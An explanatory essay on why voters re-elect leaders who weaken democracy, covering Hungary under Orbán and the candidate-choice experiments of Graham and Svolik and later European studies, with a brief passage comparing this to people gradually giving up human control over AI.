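# Whether voters trade democratic principles for party and policy, and whether they would do the same with human control over AI

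## Elections as a check on leaders who weaken democracy

Most people in democracies say they support democracy, but many vote for leaders who weaken it. Political scientists use the term "democratic backsliding" for the gradual weakening of elections, civil liberties or limits on the executive by elected leaders. These leaders usually have to stand for re-election, often several times, before their hold on power is secure, and voters often re-elect them.

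Almost wherever pollsters ask, people say they support democracy. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1966 that nearly every American claimed to think democracy the best form of government, and *Democracy in America* (Graham and Svolik 2020) describes that as still the conventional wisdom. According to *Polarization versus Democracy* (Svolik 2019), between 70 and 90 percent of Venezuelans endorsed democracy in surveys through the 2000s. In those same years President Hugo Chávez was dismantling Venezuela's democracy, and he kept winning elections. So did Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey and Viktor Orbán in Hungary, typically with double-digit leads over their main rivals. Svolik doubts that manipulation or intimidation can account for leads of that size.

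### How a government weakens democracy by law

In 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the Hungarian vote. A 1989 electoral law turned that into 68 percent of the seats in the single-chamber parliament, more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. According to Scheppele's *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (2022), the government amended the constitution twelve times in its first year. One early amendment removed a rule that replacing the whole constitution required the consent of four-fifths of parliament. Before the year was out, Orbán had presented a new constitution, which parliament debated for nine days and passed on a party-line vote.

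The new text cut the number of seats in parliament by half. Most people welcomed this, since the old chamber was large and expensive, but it meant every electoral district had to be redrawn. The government drew the new boundaries in private and wrote them into a statute that only another two-thirds majority could change. Districts where the left was strong held up to about 90,000 voters, while districts where Fidesz was strong held as few as 60,000. One study that Scheppele cites calculated that, under this map, Fidesz would finish ten seats ahead if the two sides won equal numbers of votes, and would have won the 2006 election, which it lost.

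Hungary's government stopped placing state advertising in critical news outlets, and in 2011 it set up a media council with the power to impose ruinous fines. Over the following years it used its two-thirds majorities to fill positions in the constitutional court, the prosecution service and the state audit office, according to PACE's *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026), a report by election observers from the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly.

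Almost all of this went through parliament in proper form, and some of it had a respectable justification, as is typical when leaders weaken democracy. Svolik notes that such measures rarely violate democratic principles outright on their own, but together they tilt elections in the incumbent's favor. Haggard and Kaufman studied sixteen cases from several continents in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* and concluded that small steps divide and disorient the opposition, which cannot agree on when to raise the alarm. Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries' political freedom every year, moved Hungary from Free to Partly Free only in 2019, nine years after Orbán took office.

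### Why the check falls to voters

Bermeo found in *On Democratic Backsliding* that open coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War, while elected leaders' piecemeal removal of limits on their own power had become more common. She uses "democratic backsliding" more broadly than most later writers, for any state-led weakening of democratic institutions, including coups. Svolik examined the 197 occasions between 1973 and 2018 on which Freedom House downgraded a country from Free or Partly Free. Elected leaders subverting their own democracies accounted for 88 of them and military coups for 46. Most of the others involved civil conflict, failing state authority or rulers who had never won an election. By his classification, elected leaders have been responsible for four out of every five democratic breakdowns since the 2000s.

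Public opinion can do very little about a coup. In February 1973, amid strikes and hyperinflation, 73 percent of people surveyed in Santiago opposed a military government for Chile, but the military took power seven months later. Anyone who resisted faced prison, torture or death. Unlike a general, an elected leader needs votes, at least at the start, and usually needs enough of them to control the legislature as well. Citizens who object can stop such a leader by voting for somebody else, which carries no great danger in a country that is still mostly democratic.

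The electoral check is voters' power to deter undemocratic acts by defeating the politicians who commit them. According to Graham and Svolik, it works only if politicians expect that, if they behave undemocratically, enough of their own supporters will desert them to make them lose. The check depends on supporters because the leader's opponents would vote against him anyway.

How many supporters must defect for a leader to lose depends on the race, on whether they switch to a rival or stay home, and on the electoral rules. Suppose a leader would win 55 percent of the vote against a single rival. If six of those 55 switch to the rival, he loses by 49 to 51. If the same six stay home, he still wins by 49 to 45. Backsliding leaders also change the rules. In 2014 and 2018, Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with less than half the vote. The electoral check is therefore strongest early on, when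 the individual measures look least alarming, and each measure that succeeds raises the number of defectors needed.

Whether elections deter a leader depends as much on how he expects his supporters to react as on how many of them actually defect. If he believes they will tolerate a rigged map, he will draw one, and even voters who later remove him will have failed to deter him. In Hungary's election on 12 April 2026, a new party, TISZA, led by Péter Magyar, won 53.2 percent of the list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, and Orbán conceded that night. *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik 2026) attributes the result to Magyar winning over Orbán voters who were tired of corruption and poor results. PACE's observers also point to stagnation, very high inflation and declining public services, though they report a growing demand for an end to the capture of state institutions as well. Enough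 voters defected to remove Orbán, but it is much less clear how much of that defection was punishment for undemocratic acts. Another leader could conclude from the result that he can redraw the districts as long as he keeps prices down.

### How a candidate-choice experiment works

Researchers cannot separate voters' motives in a real election of that kind, because the economy, the scandals, the challenger and the state of the constitution all affect the same vote. Asking people directly whether they value democracy does not help much either, since the question encourages the approved answer and people give up nothing by choosing it. Many researchers therefore use candidate-choice experiments (also called conjoint experiments), surveys in which respondents choose between invented candidates whose attributes a computer assigns at random. Here is an invented pair, modelled on those Graham and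 Svolik used for elections to an American state legislature.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Republican | Democrat |
| Age and profession | 52, lawyer | 47, teacher |
| State income tax | Cut it for everyone | Raise it for high earners |
| Marijuana | Keep it illegal | Legalize it |
| Also known for | Backing a plan to close polling stations in areas that vote Democratic | Sitting on the committee that sets the legislature's timetable |

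The plan to close polling stations is an undemocratic position, meaning a proposal or act that violates fair elections, civil liberties or checks and balances. Frederiksen (2023) uses a similar definition in *Support and Opposition to Undemocratic Politicians*, counting a politician's behaviour as undemocratic if it skews electoral competition in his favour, compromises rights such as free speech and assembly, or influences the courts for his benefit. The profile does not call the plan undemocratic or voter suppression. The plan is one line among several, so that respondents do not guess what the researchers are studying. In other pairs, the computer assigns the mirror image of the plan to a Democrat.

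Suppose a respondent who usually votes Republican and wants lower taxes picks A. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she approves of the plan, hasn't thought about it, or dislikes it but wants the tax cut more.

The computer randomly gives A's profile either the polling-station plan or a harmless line like B's. Pairs in which both candidates have harmless lines form the control condition, and pairs in which one candidate holds an undemocratic position form the treatment condition. Because the assignment is random, the two conditions are alike on average in every other respect, including the proportions of Republican respondents, candidates who are lawyers, and tax cuts on offer. If A wins less often in the treatment condition, the undemocratic position is the reason. Graham and Svolik ran their version in August and September 2018 with 1,691 American voters, each of whom made sixteen choices,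 including four control pairs and seven treatment pairs of this kind.

The difference between A's vote share in the two conditions is the average effect of the undemocratic position. This average covers all the computer-generated pairs of candidates and all respondents, including those who would never desert their party and those who would do so at once. When two candidates belong to the same party or hold nearly identical policies, a respondent gives up little by rejecting the undemocratic one. A study with many such pairs will therefore find a larger average effect than one in which the candidates look like real opponents. The choices are also hypothetical, and researchers disagree about how well they reflect real votes.

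Results can be given in percentage points or as a percentage of a candidate's original support, and the two are easy to mix up. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, a candidate who won 50.0 percent of the choices in the control condition won 38.3 percent when he held an undemocratic position. He lost 11.7 percentage points, or about 23 percent of his original support. When respondents chose between a candidate of their own party and one from the other party, an undemocratic position reduced support for their own party's candidate from 63.1 to 54.8 percent. He lost 8.3 points, or 13.1 percent of the people who would otherwise have backed him.

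Voters punish undemocratic candidates from their own party less than undemocratic candidates in general, whether the loss is measured in percentage points (8.3 against 11.7) or as a share of the voters who would otherwise have chosen the candidate (13 percent against 23). The paper's summary of findings can suggest the opposite because it gives 11.7 percent for candidates in general, which is in points, and 13.1 percent for co-partisans, which is a share. Points decide an election, but the share is the better guide to defection, which here means voting against a candidate because of his undemocratic position when one would otherwise have chosen him.

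### Four explanations

Svolik rejects two simple explanations for why voters keep leaders who weaken democracy: that they do not notice backsliding in time, and that they never cared much about democracy. Against the first, he notes that Erdoğan had been in power for more than a decade before Freedom House rated Turkey Not Free in 2018, and that his critics had been warning about him for years. Against the second, he cites surveys that show plenty of support for democracy. He dismisses both explanations a little too quickly, because people can hear a warning for ten years and think it false, and they can tell a pollster that democracy matters to them without having the independence of an electoral commission in mind.

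Researchers have proposed four competing explanations. Svolik argues that voters make a knowing trade: they recognize an act as undemocratic and dislike it, but accept it to get their party or policies. A second explanation is that partisan loyalty biases how people interpret what politicians do, so supporters sincerely fail to see violations by their own side. A third is that many citizens care little about process and judge a government by what it delivers. Finally, some researchers think that voters are more committed to democracy than they appear, and that the usual measures miss this commitment.

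Several of these explanations could be true at once, of different voters or of the same voter at different times, but the remedy depends on which explains the most votes. *Why do we vote for undemocratic politicians* (2026), a literature review, supports the view that most voters put party loyalty ahead of democratic principles. If they do so knowingly, telling them that their candidate has broken the rules gives them no new information, and the remedy has to be making it easier to vote for someone else. If they sincerely see no violation, information might change some votes if it comes from a source they trust.

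People may face a similar trade with artificial intelligence. Human control over AI here means people's practical ability to understand, correct, overrule or withdraw AI systems that make or carry out decisions. People could give up that ability gradually in return for quicker service or decisions that go their way. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through such steps. Many people who say that a human should stay in charge might hold that view about as firmly as the Venezuelans in those surveys held their stated support for democracy, and in most cases they would have no candidate to vote out.

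## The view that voters knowingly trade democracy for party and policy

If a candidate says he will ignore the courts, a supporter who objects can vote against him, but she then helps to elect someone whose policies on taxes, schools and immigration she likes less. In Svolik's account, supporters weigh their objection against those unwanted policies. Many will switch their vote when the candidates' policies differ little, but a voter who values democracy just as much may stay with her candidate when they differ a lot. Polarization can therefore make voters less likely to punish undemocratic candidates, even if no voter cares less about democracy.

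Graham and Svolik make the strongest case for this view, because they model the trade mathematically and then test the model's predictions in their 2018 survey experiment. The model builds on an earlier one by Svolik, in which candidates choose both their policies and their positions on democracy. The joint paper treats both as fixed, to match the experiment, in which a computer sets them. In *Why Do Americans Accept Democratic Backsliding?* (2020), a podcast episode from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Graham said that people will often "hold their nose" and choose what they see as the lesser of two evils.

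### The model

Each voter has a favorite policy x somewhere on a line from left to right, and candidate j offers a platform xⱼ on the same line. The voter's payoff from candidate j is

u = −α(x − xⱼ)² − δMⱼ

The first term is her loss from policy. It is zero if the candidate offers exactly what she wants, and because the distance is squared, a platform twice as far away makes the loss four times as large. The weight she gives to the issue is α (alpha). M stands for "manipulation" and equals 1 if the candidate holds an undemocratic position and 0 if he does not, so δ (delta) is her loss from an undemocratic position. She votes for the candidate who gives her the higher payoff.

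Every voter in the model has a positive δ because Graham and Svolik treat democracy as a valence issue, political scientists' term for an issue on which all voters want the same thing. Honesty is another example, while taxes are a positional issue, on which voters disagree. Nobody in the model likes the undemocratic act, overlooks it or mistakes it for fair play, so anyone who votes for the undemocratic candidate knows what she is giving up.

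Now let candidate 1 stand to the right of candidate 2, so that x₁ is greater than x₂, and let only candidate 1 take an undemocratic position. The swing voter is the person for whom the two candidates are equally bad:

α(x − x₁)² + δ = α(x − x₂)²

Moving the policy terms to one side gives

α[(x − x₂)² − (x − x₁)²] = δ

The expression in square brackets is a difference of two squares, and it simplifies to 2(x₁ − x₂) times the distance between x and the midpoint of the two platforms. Dividing through gives the swing voter's position:

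x = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + δ/(2α(x₁ − x₂))

If neither candidate did anything undemocratic, everyone would vote for the nearer candidate, and the swing voter would be at the midpoint between the two. Candidate 1's undemocratic position moves the swing voter towards him by the amount in the last term. People between the midpoint and the new swing voter prefer candidate 1's policies but vote against him. People further to the right dislike his undemocratic position just as much but still vote for him.

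### A worked example

In this example, voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1, α is 1 and δ is 0.1. Both pairs of platforms below have their midpoint at 0.5, so each candidate would win half the vote if both respected democratic principles.

| | Platforms at 0.7 and 0.3 | Platforms at 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between platforms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Shift in the swing voter | 0.1 ÷ (2 × 0.4) = 0.125 | 0.1 ÷ (2 × 0.8) = 0.0625 |
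| New swing voter | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| Undemocratic candidate's vote | 37.5% | 43.75% |
| Loss | 12.5 points | 6.25 points |

Doubling the distance between the platforms halves the penalty. For example, when the platforms are at 0.7 and 0.3, a voter at 0.6 has policy losses of 0.01 with candidate 1 and 0.09 with candidate 2. Candidate 1's advantage is 0.08, which is less than the 0.1 she loses from his undemocratic position, so she defects. When the platforms are at 0.9 and 0.1, her views on policy and democracy are the same, but her policy losses are 0.09 and 0.25. Both candidates are now further from her, but candidate 1's advantage has grown to 0.16, so she stays with him.

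Doubling α, the weight that voters give to policy, also halves the penalty. Doubling δ doubles it.

### Why a divided electorate punishes less

In the worked example, the polarization is between the candidates' platforms. Voters' policy preferences can also polarize while the platforms stay fixed. The formula gives the swing voter's position, but the number of votes a candidate loses depends on how many voters are between that position and the midpoint.

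With platforms at 0.7 and 0.3, voters between 0.5 and 0.625 desert candidate 1. If most voters are near the two ends, that range might contain only 5 percent of the electorate, and he would lose 5 points instead of 12.5. If most are near the center, it might contain 30 percent, and he would lose 30 points.

If candidate 2 is the undemocratic one instead, the swing voter moves left to 0.375. Everyone between 0.375 and 0.625 therefore votes for whichever candidate respects democracy. Graham and Svolik call these people "democracy first" voters and everyone else "policy first" voters. If voters are spread evenly, a quarter of them are "democracy first", although every voter has the same δ. The label describes where a voter stands relative to the candidates, so she can change groups when the parties nominate different people.

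Graham and Svolik (2019) prove in their online appendix that, in general, a more U-shaped electorate has fewer voters who put democracy first. They count one electorate as more U-shaped than another if more of its voters lie beyond any given distance on either side of the median. That leaves fewer voters in the middle band, where voters put democracy first.

They also work out a version in which chance influences each vote, so an undemocratic position makes a voter less likely to choose the candidate but does not determine the vote. In this version, people who slightly prefer the undemocratic candidate are the most likely to defect. His strongest supporters would give up too much by defecting, and most of his opponents would not have voted for him anyway.

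A second issue can make a voter more or less likely to defect. Suppose candidate 1 stands at 0.7 and candidate 2 at 0.3 on both taxes and immigration. A voter at 0.6 on both issues prefers candidate 1 by 0.08 on each, and the total of 0.16 outweighs δ, so she stays with candidate 1. For a voter at 0.6 on taxes and 0.4 on immigration, the candidates' advantages cancel out, so the undemocratic position decides his vote. Political scientists have long argued that democracy is more stable when voters' loyalties cut across one another in this way, and the model offers an explanation based on how individual voters choose.

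The model takes the candidates' positions as given, so it cannot predict whether a politician who plans to weaken the courts would first make his policies more moderate, to keep centrist voters, or more extreme.

### What respondents thought of the practices beforehand

Nothing so far proves that real voters recognize undemocratic acts as undemocratic. Graham and Svolik therefore surveyed their respondents twice, asking for their opinions first and presenting the choices between candidates one to three weeks later. In the first survey, respondents rated practices that the researchers described as coming from around the world, without mentioning American parties. These included general versions of the candidates' positions in the second survey.

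The table gives each position's average rating, from 0 (completely undemocratic) to 1 (completely democratic), and the share of the vote that candidates later lost for holding it. The last two rows are kinds of personal misconduct, which the researchers added for comparison.

| What the candidate supported or did | Earlier rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Said the governor should prosecute journalists who accuse him of misconduct without revealing their sources | 0.26 | 16.1 |
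| Said the governor should ignore unfavorable rulings by judges the other party appointed | 0.27 | 14.1 |
| Supported cutting polling stations in areas that back the other party | 0.25 | 12.8 |
| Supported a district map giving his party 10 extra seats despite a decline in the polls | 0.30 | 12.5 |
| Supported a district map giving his party 2 extra seats despite a decline in the polls | 0.30 | 10.6 |
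| Said the governor should rule by executive order if the other party's legislators do not cooperate | 0.35 | 10.5 |
| Said the governor should ban rallies by far-left or far-right groups in the state capital | 0.29 | 10.2 |
| Reportedly had multiple extramarital affairs | – | 17.1 |
| Had a conviction for underpaying federal income tax | – | 21.1 |

On average, respondents rated all of these practices as undemocratic. They gave higher scores to a military overthrow of a corrupt government (0.42) and to journalists frequently disagreeing with the president (0.70). Given these ratings, it is hard to argue that Americans tolerate such practices because they do not know what democracy is. Graham and Svolik's main results barely changed when they repeated the analysis using each respondent's own rating of the practice in question, to account for any respondents who did not object to it.

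The ratings are weaker evidence about what respondents were thinking when they chose a candidate. The statement "The government cut the number of polling stations in areas that support the opposition" is clearly a complaint. But when a Republican proposes the same cut, a Republican voter who rated it as undemocratic two weeks earlier may assume that few people used those stations. Researchers who favor biased perception as the explanation would expect this.

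Most of the positions had real precedents. Graham and Svolik cite Maryland's Democratic governor, who admitted he had hoped the state's 2011 map would turn a Republican seat Democratic, and Republican-controlled election boards in North Carolina that removed early-voting sites from large universities. They knew of no recent case as flagrant as the proposal to prosecute journalists, which respondents punished most. Candidates lost fewer votes for the more familiar practices, such as redrawing districts for a small advantage.

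### What respondents gave up

Each candidate in the experiment had one economic policy, on income tax or school funding, and one social policy, on immigration or marijuana. Each subject had four possible platforms, running from left to right. Respondents had already rated all sixteen platforms in the first survey, so the researchers knew how close each candidate's policies were to each respondent's views.

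Graham and Svolik recruited people through Lucid, a company that finds survey respondents on many websites, and weighted the answers to match census figures. A little over half of those they invited back finished the second survey. They hid the "next" button for twenty seconds to encourage people to read the profiles.

The undemocratic positions lowered candidates' vote share by 11.7 points on average, while none of the seven neutral positions in the control pairs had a measurable effect. Besides the control and treatment pairs, each respondent saw two pairs that tested the effect of the affairs and the tax conviction, and three that varied the design, including one in which both candidates held undemocratic positions.

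The loss was smaller when respondents would have given up more by defecting, much as the model predicts. A candidate who took an undemocratic position lost 12.9 points when the two candidates were about equally close to a respondent on policy, and 3.0 points when one was far closer than the other. Graham and Svolik conclude that centrists punish undemocratic candidates at four times the rate that extremists do.

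The estimate for extremists in that comparison is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 11. It also includes people far from the undemocratic candidate on policy. Only 13 percent of them supported him even when he held a neutral position, so his support among them could not fall much. A better comparison excludes them. Among respondents only slightly closer to the undemocratic candidate than to his rival, his support fell by 14.4 points, while among those much closer to him it fell by 5.6 points, from 87.0 to 81.4 percent. The first effect is about two and a half times as large as the second, and the second could still be zero.

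Support for the undemocratic candidate fell most among respondents who moderately preferred his policies, from 70.2 to 49.6 percent. They correspond to the voters in the model who prefer a candidate, but not by enough to overlook his undemocratic behavior.

"Centrist" and "extremist" are also misleading names for these groups. The computer varied the candidates' policies, so the same respondent could be in one group for one pair of candidates and in the other group for the next. The finding is therefore mostly about the choice a voter faces and only partly about the kind of person she is.

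Polarization between the candidates' platforms had a similar effect. Undemocratic candidates lost 15.9 points when the two candidates offered the same policies or differed in ways that canceled out. The loss fell to between 11 and 12 points when the platforms were moderately far apart, and to 3.5 points or less at the largest distances. Few pairs were that far apart, and the estimates there are rough. Graham and Svolik report a comparable pattern in a real election in Montana, where a candidate assaulted a reporter. Graham told the Niskanen Center that Svolik had found the same result in Venezuela.

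### Why the penalty falls to 3.5 points in realistic contests

Because the computer assigned policies without regard to party, many pairs would be strange in an American election. A Republican might want to raise taxes on high earners while his Democratic rival wanted to abolish the state income tax. Graham and Svolik gradually removed such pairs until only those remained in which a Democrat faced a Republican, their platforms differed, and the Republican stood to the right of the Democrat on both policies. In these pairs, a candidate who took an undemocratic position lost 3.5 points, compared with 11.7 in the full set.

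The figure can be smaller in the realistic pairs even if voters value democracy just as much. In the full set of pairs, a voter might prefer one candidate's party and the other's position on immigration. In the realistic pairs, she usually prefers the same candidate on party and both policies, so the undemocratic position has to outweigh all three together to change her vote.

Graham and Svolik also estimated how much weight respondents gave to each consideration. Social policy accounted for 32.8 percent, economic policy for 27.1, party for 22.0 and democracy, slightly behind, for 18.1. A typical respondent would accept an economic or social policy about half the scale further from her ideal to avoid an undemocratic candidate. An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's support about four-fifths as much as belonging to the other party did.

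These estimates imply that if two candidates are otherwise alike, an undemocratic position cuts a candidate's chance of winning a respondent's vote from 50 percent to about 36. If the candidate shares the respondent's party and is closer to her than his opponent is by half the scale on each policy, an undemocratic position cuts his chance only from about 87 percent to 79, even though the weight on democracy is the same in both calculations.

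For this reason the 3.5 percent figure is easy to misread. Graham told the Niskanen Center that news coverage had turned it into a claim that only 3.5 percent of people care about democracy, which he called destructive. In the worked example above, every voter cares equally about democracy, but when the platforms are at 0.9 and 0.1, only 6.25 percent change their vote because of it. The number of defectors measures how many voters were willing to give up the candidate they otherwise preferred in that particular contest, and voters who stay with their candidate may still strongly disapprove of him.

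### Voting against one's own party

When a Democrat faced a Republican, a candidate who took an undemocratic position lost 13.1 percent of his supporters from his own party. This is a net figure, so any voters the position attracted would offset an equal number of defectors. Someone who defects when the candidates are similar may stay when they are far apart, so the figure does not mean that a fixed 13 percent of Americans will always put democracy first.

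Supporters from the other party were much more likely than those from his own to abandon a candidate who held an undemocratic position. In the control pairs, 37.0 percent of respondents chose the other party's candidate, and this fell to 24.4 percent when he held such a position. He lost about a third of his supporters from outside his party, compared with about an eighth of those inside it.

Results also differed by strength of party attachment. Among independents who leaned Democratic, support for the Democrat fell from 57.1 to 44.4 percent when he was the undemocratic candidate. Among those who leaned Republican, support for an undemocratic Republican fell from 57.7 to 47.4 percent. Both groups would have defeated their own side's undemocratic candidate, while strong Democrats and strong Republicans would have elected theirs, with 59.6 and 65.1 percent. Graham and Svolik also tested whether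 stronger partisans are generally less willing to punish undemocratic candidates. The estimate suggested they are, but it was too imprecise to rule out no difference.

Party loyalty could produce these results solely because a Democrat who abandons an undemocratic Democrat helps to elect a Republican. When both candidates belong to the same party, abandoning one does not help the other party. Undemocratic candidates lost 13.3 points in these contests, compared with 10.4 when the parties differed, although the difference is only just statistically significant.

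What voters would lose by crossing party lines does not fully explain why they tolerate undemocratic candidates. Graham and Svolik's figures show that strong partisans were more lenient towards their own side even when both candidates came from the same party and the vote could not change which party won. Strong Democrats gave the undemocratic candidate 43.8 percent of their votes when both candidates were Democrats and 34.5 percent when both were Republicans. Strong Republicans gave the undemocratic candidate 41.1 percent when both were Republicans and 31.5 percent when both were Democrats.

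This is a partisan double standard, and the original model has no room for it. Graham and Svolik therefore added a term, π, that reduces δ when the voter and the candidate belong to the same party:

δ(1 − π)

A π of 0 would mean that voters judge both parties by the same standard, and a π of 1 would mean that they punish only the other party. The estimate is 0.484, with a confidence interval from 0.358 to 0.605, so respondents counted an undemocratic position about half as heavily against a candidate from their own party as against one from the other party. In the worked example with platforms at 0.7 and 0.3, this would reduce δ from 0.1 to about 0.052 for voters in candidate 1's party. If everyone on his side of the midpoint belonged to his party, he would lose about 6.5 points instead of 12.5.

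The estimate measures the double standard but does not explain it. One explanation, which fits the idea of a knowing trade quite well, is that voters want the advantage for their party. Most of the undemocratic positions in the experiment would help the candidate's party, so a Democratic voter who sees that a map is unfair may still welcome the extra Democratic seats, even in a primary. Alternatively, she may sincerely think the map is less unfair because a Democrat drew it. She would vote the same way in either case, and the experiment recorded only votes, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

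### The comparison with affairs and unpaid tax

Respondents punished personal misconduct more than any of the undemocratic positions. Extramarital affairs reduced a candidate's support by 17.1 points and a conviction for underpaying tax reduced it by 21.1, while prosecuting journalists, the most damaging undemocratic position, reduced it by 16.1. Graham and Svolik see this as a sign that Americans give little weight to democratic principles.

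The comparison is not quite fair. The tax offender already had a criminal conviction, while the undemocratic candidates had only supported a proposal or said what a governor should do. Respondents may well treat a proven crime as more serious than a stated opinion. A tax conviction also does nothing for the candidate's party, whereas closing the other side's polling stations might. A candidate whom a court had found to have broken the law by closing those stations would be a closer match.

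Graham drew a different lesson from these results when he spoke to the Niskanen Center. He argued that voters can dislike a scandal and still decide that other things matter more, so a scandal that doesn't change votes does not show that people are indifferent to it. His examples were Senator Bob Menendez, whom New Jersey re-elected after a significant scandal, and social conservatives who supported Donald Trump even though he was not always consistent with their values.

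### Why a small penalty can still decide a close race

If 3.5 percentage points of the vote switch to his rival, a candidate who would have won 51 to 49 loses 47.5 to 52.5, but one who would have won 55 to 45 still wins 51.5 to 48.5.

Graham and Svolik calculate that the penalty would change the result only where the winning margin was below about 6.9 points. Margins were that small in 5.1 percent of US House districts in 2016 (about 22 of 435) and 15.2 percent in 2018 (about 66). Most members could therefore have taken one of these positions and kept their seats, but if all of a party's candidates did so, the party might lose enough close races to lose a narrow majority.

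Voters who stay home add a little to the penalty. After each choice, Graham and Svolik asked whether the respondent would vote in such an election. When they counted only those who said yes, the average loss across all pairs grew by 1.4 points. A politician also weighs the penalty against what he stands to gain. He has good reason to redraw a map if doing so loses his party 3.5 points but makes its seats safe by 10.

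In a district that one party always wins, voters could punish an undemocratic candidate only in the primary. Graham and Svolik doubt that primaries will stop such candidates, because most states exclude supporters of the other party, who would judge them most harshly. Their own figures are slightly more encouraging, since even strong partisans gave the undemocratic candidate less than half their votes when he faced a rival from the same party. If someone ran against him, he would therefore lose a primary that was otherwise even.

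## How the trade-off varies across countries, candidates and ballots

Graham and Svolik's respondents lived in one country with two large parties, and they cast one vote at a time. Researchers have since varied the country, the candidates and the ballot to see whether the penalty for an undemocratic position changes. In *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), an interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast, Svolik said he had run such experiments in about 20 countries and found hardly any where voters, on average, didn't penalize undemocratic candidates. He had also looked for smaller groups that might reward them. Parents who would rather have an obedient child than a curious one (a standard survey measure of an authoritarian personality) punished undemocratic candidates less than others did, but they still punished them.

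### Seven European countries

In autumn 2021 the polling firm Ipsos ran a version of the experiment with 10,001 people in Estonia, Germany, Poland, Serbia, Spain, Sweden and Ukraine. Svolik designed it with three researchers at the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation linked to Germany's Social Democrats. Each respondent made 20 choices between two candidates for the national legislature. Each candidate was described by a party, two policies and a statement that was either neutral or undemocratic.

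Avramovska, Lutz and colleagues (2022), in *How democratically elected politicians get away with autocratizing their country*, put the average penalty at 7.8 points. A candidate who would otherwise have won half the vote therefore won 42.2 percent, losing about 16 percent of his support, compared with 23 percent in the American experiment. Swedes punished undemocratic candidates most (10.0 points), followed by Poles (9.2), and Spaniards punished them least (5.9). A country's democratic record poorly predicted its place in this ranking, since Spain was an established democracy, while Poland's ruling party, Law and Justice, had been attacking Polish democracy for years.

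The penalty also depended on the act. Candidates lost 12.2 points for encouraging supporters to violently disrupt opponents' rallies and 10.0 for wanting to prosecute journalists who accused the president or prime minister of corruption. They lost only 5.4 points on average for wanting to pass laws without parliamentary debate, but the penalty ranged from 3.3 points in Germany to 14.5 in Poland. Avramovska and colleagues suggest that Poles and Serbs punished this position more because fast-track lawmaking was already a pressing issue in their countries. In the American experiment, however, candidates lost fewer votes for the more familiar practices. Perhaps voters come to see a practice as normal when both parties have used it for decades, but are alarmed when the current government has just taken it up.

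Parties differed more than countries did. An undemocratic candidate lost 3.4 points among Law and Justice voters and 20.9 among Swedish Green voters. *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (Svolik, Avramovska and colleagues, 2023) identifies two lenient groups in the same data. The first is supporters of far-right and nationalist parties, whom the paper calls the "illiberal right". They punished most undemocratic acts about half as heavily as mainstream voters did. The second is non-voters, who were about as lenient as the illiberal right everywhere except Serbia and Ukraine, though they were only about half as likely to say they would turn out.

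In Graham and Svolik's model, a voter can be lenient toward an undemocratic candidate because policy matters a lot to her (a high α) or because undemocratic acts don't bother her much (a low δ). Svolik and colleagues think voters on the illiberal right have a low δ. Swedes on the left and on the right both strongly favored candidates who shared their views on immigration, but those on the right punished undemocratic candidates less.

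Svolik and colleagues also considered whether these voters object only to the liberal parts of democracy, such as protections for minorities and critical organizations. The illiberal right punished a ban on foreign funding for critical non-governmental organizations at 11 percent of the mainstream rate. But it also punished a plan to direct infrastructure spending to loyal districts, which concerns fair elections, at only half the mainstream rate. Dislike of liberal causes therefore can't fully explain the weaker punishment, although a low δ is hard to distinguish from a failure to see the act as undemocratic.

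Avramovska and colleagues report a few cases in which a party's voters rewarded a particular undemocratic act. Law and Justice voters favored candidates who wanted to discipline judges, and supporters of five parties, including Germany's Christian Democrats and Sweden's Social Democrats, favored passing laws without debate. Each result comes from one party's voters and one act, in national samples of 1,000 to 2,500 people, so some may be due to chance. Across all acts combined, no party's voters rewarded undemocratic candidates.

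An average can also mislead when the parties disagree about whether an act is undemocratic. *Who will defend democracy?* (Carey, Clayton and colleagues, 2022) reports a candidate-choice experiment with ordinary citizens and major campaign donors in the United States. Both groups generally punished candidates who violated democratic principles, whichever party they came from. The exception was support for laws that require voters to show identification, which can keep eligible people from voting. Democrats and Republicans reacted very differently to candidates who supported these laws, and donors were especially divided.

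### A smaller penalty or a head start

Sharing voters' party or policies can protect an undemocratic candidate in two ways. Those voters may punish him less, or he may start with so much support that he still wins after the full penalty. Here is an invented example, in percent of the vote.

| Candidate | Support before | Penalty | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no special appeal to these voters | 50 | 10 | 40 |
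| Shares their party, and they punish him less | 65 | 4 | 61 |
| Shares their party, and they punish him just as much | 65 | 10 | 55 |

Either way, he wins only if he shares their party. Whether the penalty shrinks can decide the result when sharing their party helps him less. If it lifts him only to 58 percent, he wins with 54 percent when the penalty shrinks to 4 points and loses with 48 percent when it stays at 10. Statisticians say that party and undemocratic behavior interact if the penalty shrinks and are additive if it stays the same.

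In autumn 2020, Frederiksen ran an experiment to test which of the two happens, with about 14,000 respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Mexico and South Korea. Each respondent saw ten pairs of candidates for president or prime minister. Some candidates said it was legitimate to fight opponents in the streets if provoked, or acceptable to harass journalists who did not reveal their sources. Others wanted to close polling stations in areas that supported their opponents, or ignore rulings by judges appointed by opposing parties. The profiles also described each candidate's reputation for handling the economy and fighting corruption.

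Svolik told Democracy Paradox that Singapore was his prime example of voters tolerating more from a competent leader, because voters there keep re-electing a party that restricts civil liberties but has overseen extraordinary growth and a high degree of security. Frederiksen (2022), in *Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?*, found that competent candidates won more support but were still penalized for undemocratic behavior. An undemocratic candidate could therefore do well because he seemed competent, even though voters held his behavior against him.

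In a second article based on the same experiment, Frederiksen found much the same for party and policy. Respondents punished candidates about equally whether they liked or disliked the candidate's party. Where policy agreement made a difference, they punished candidates they agreed with slightly more. The average penalty was modest throughout.

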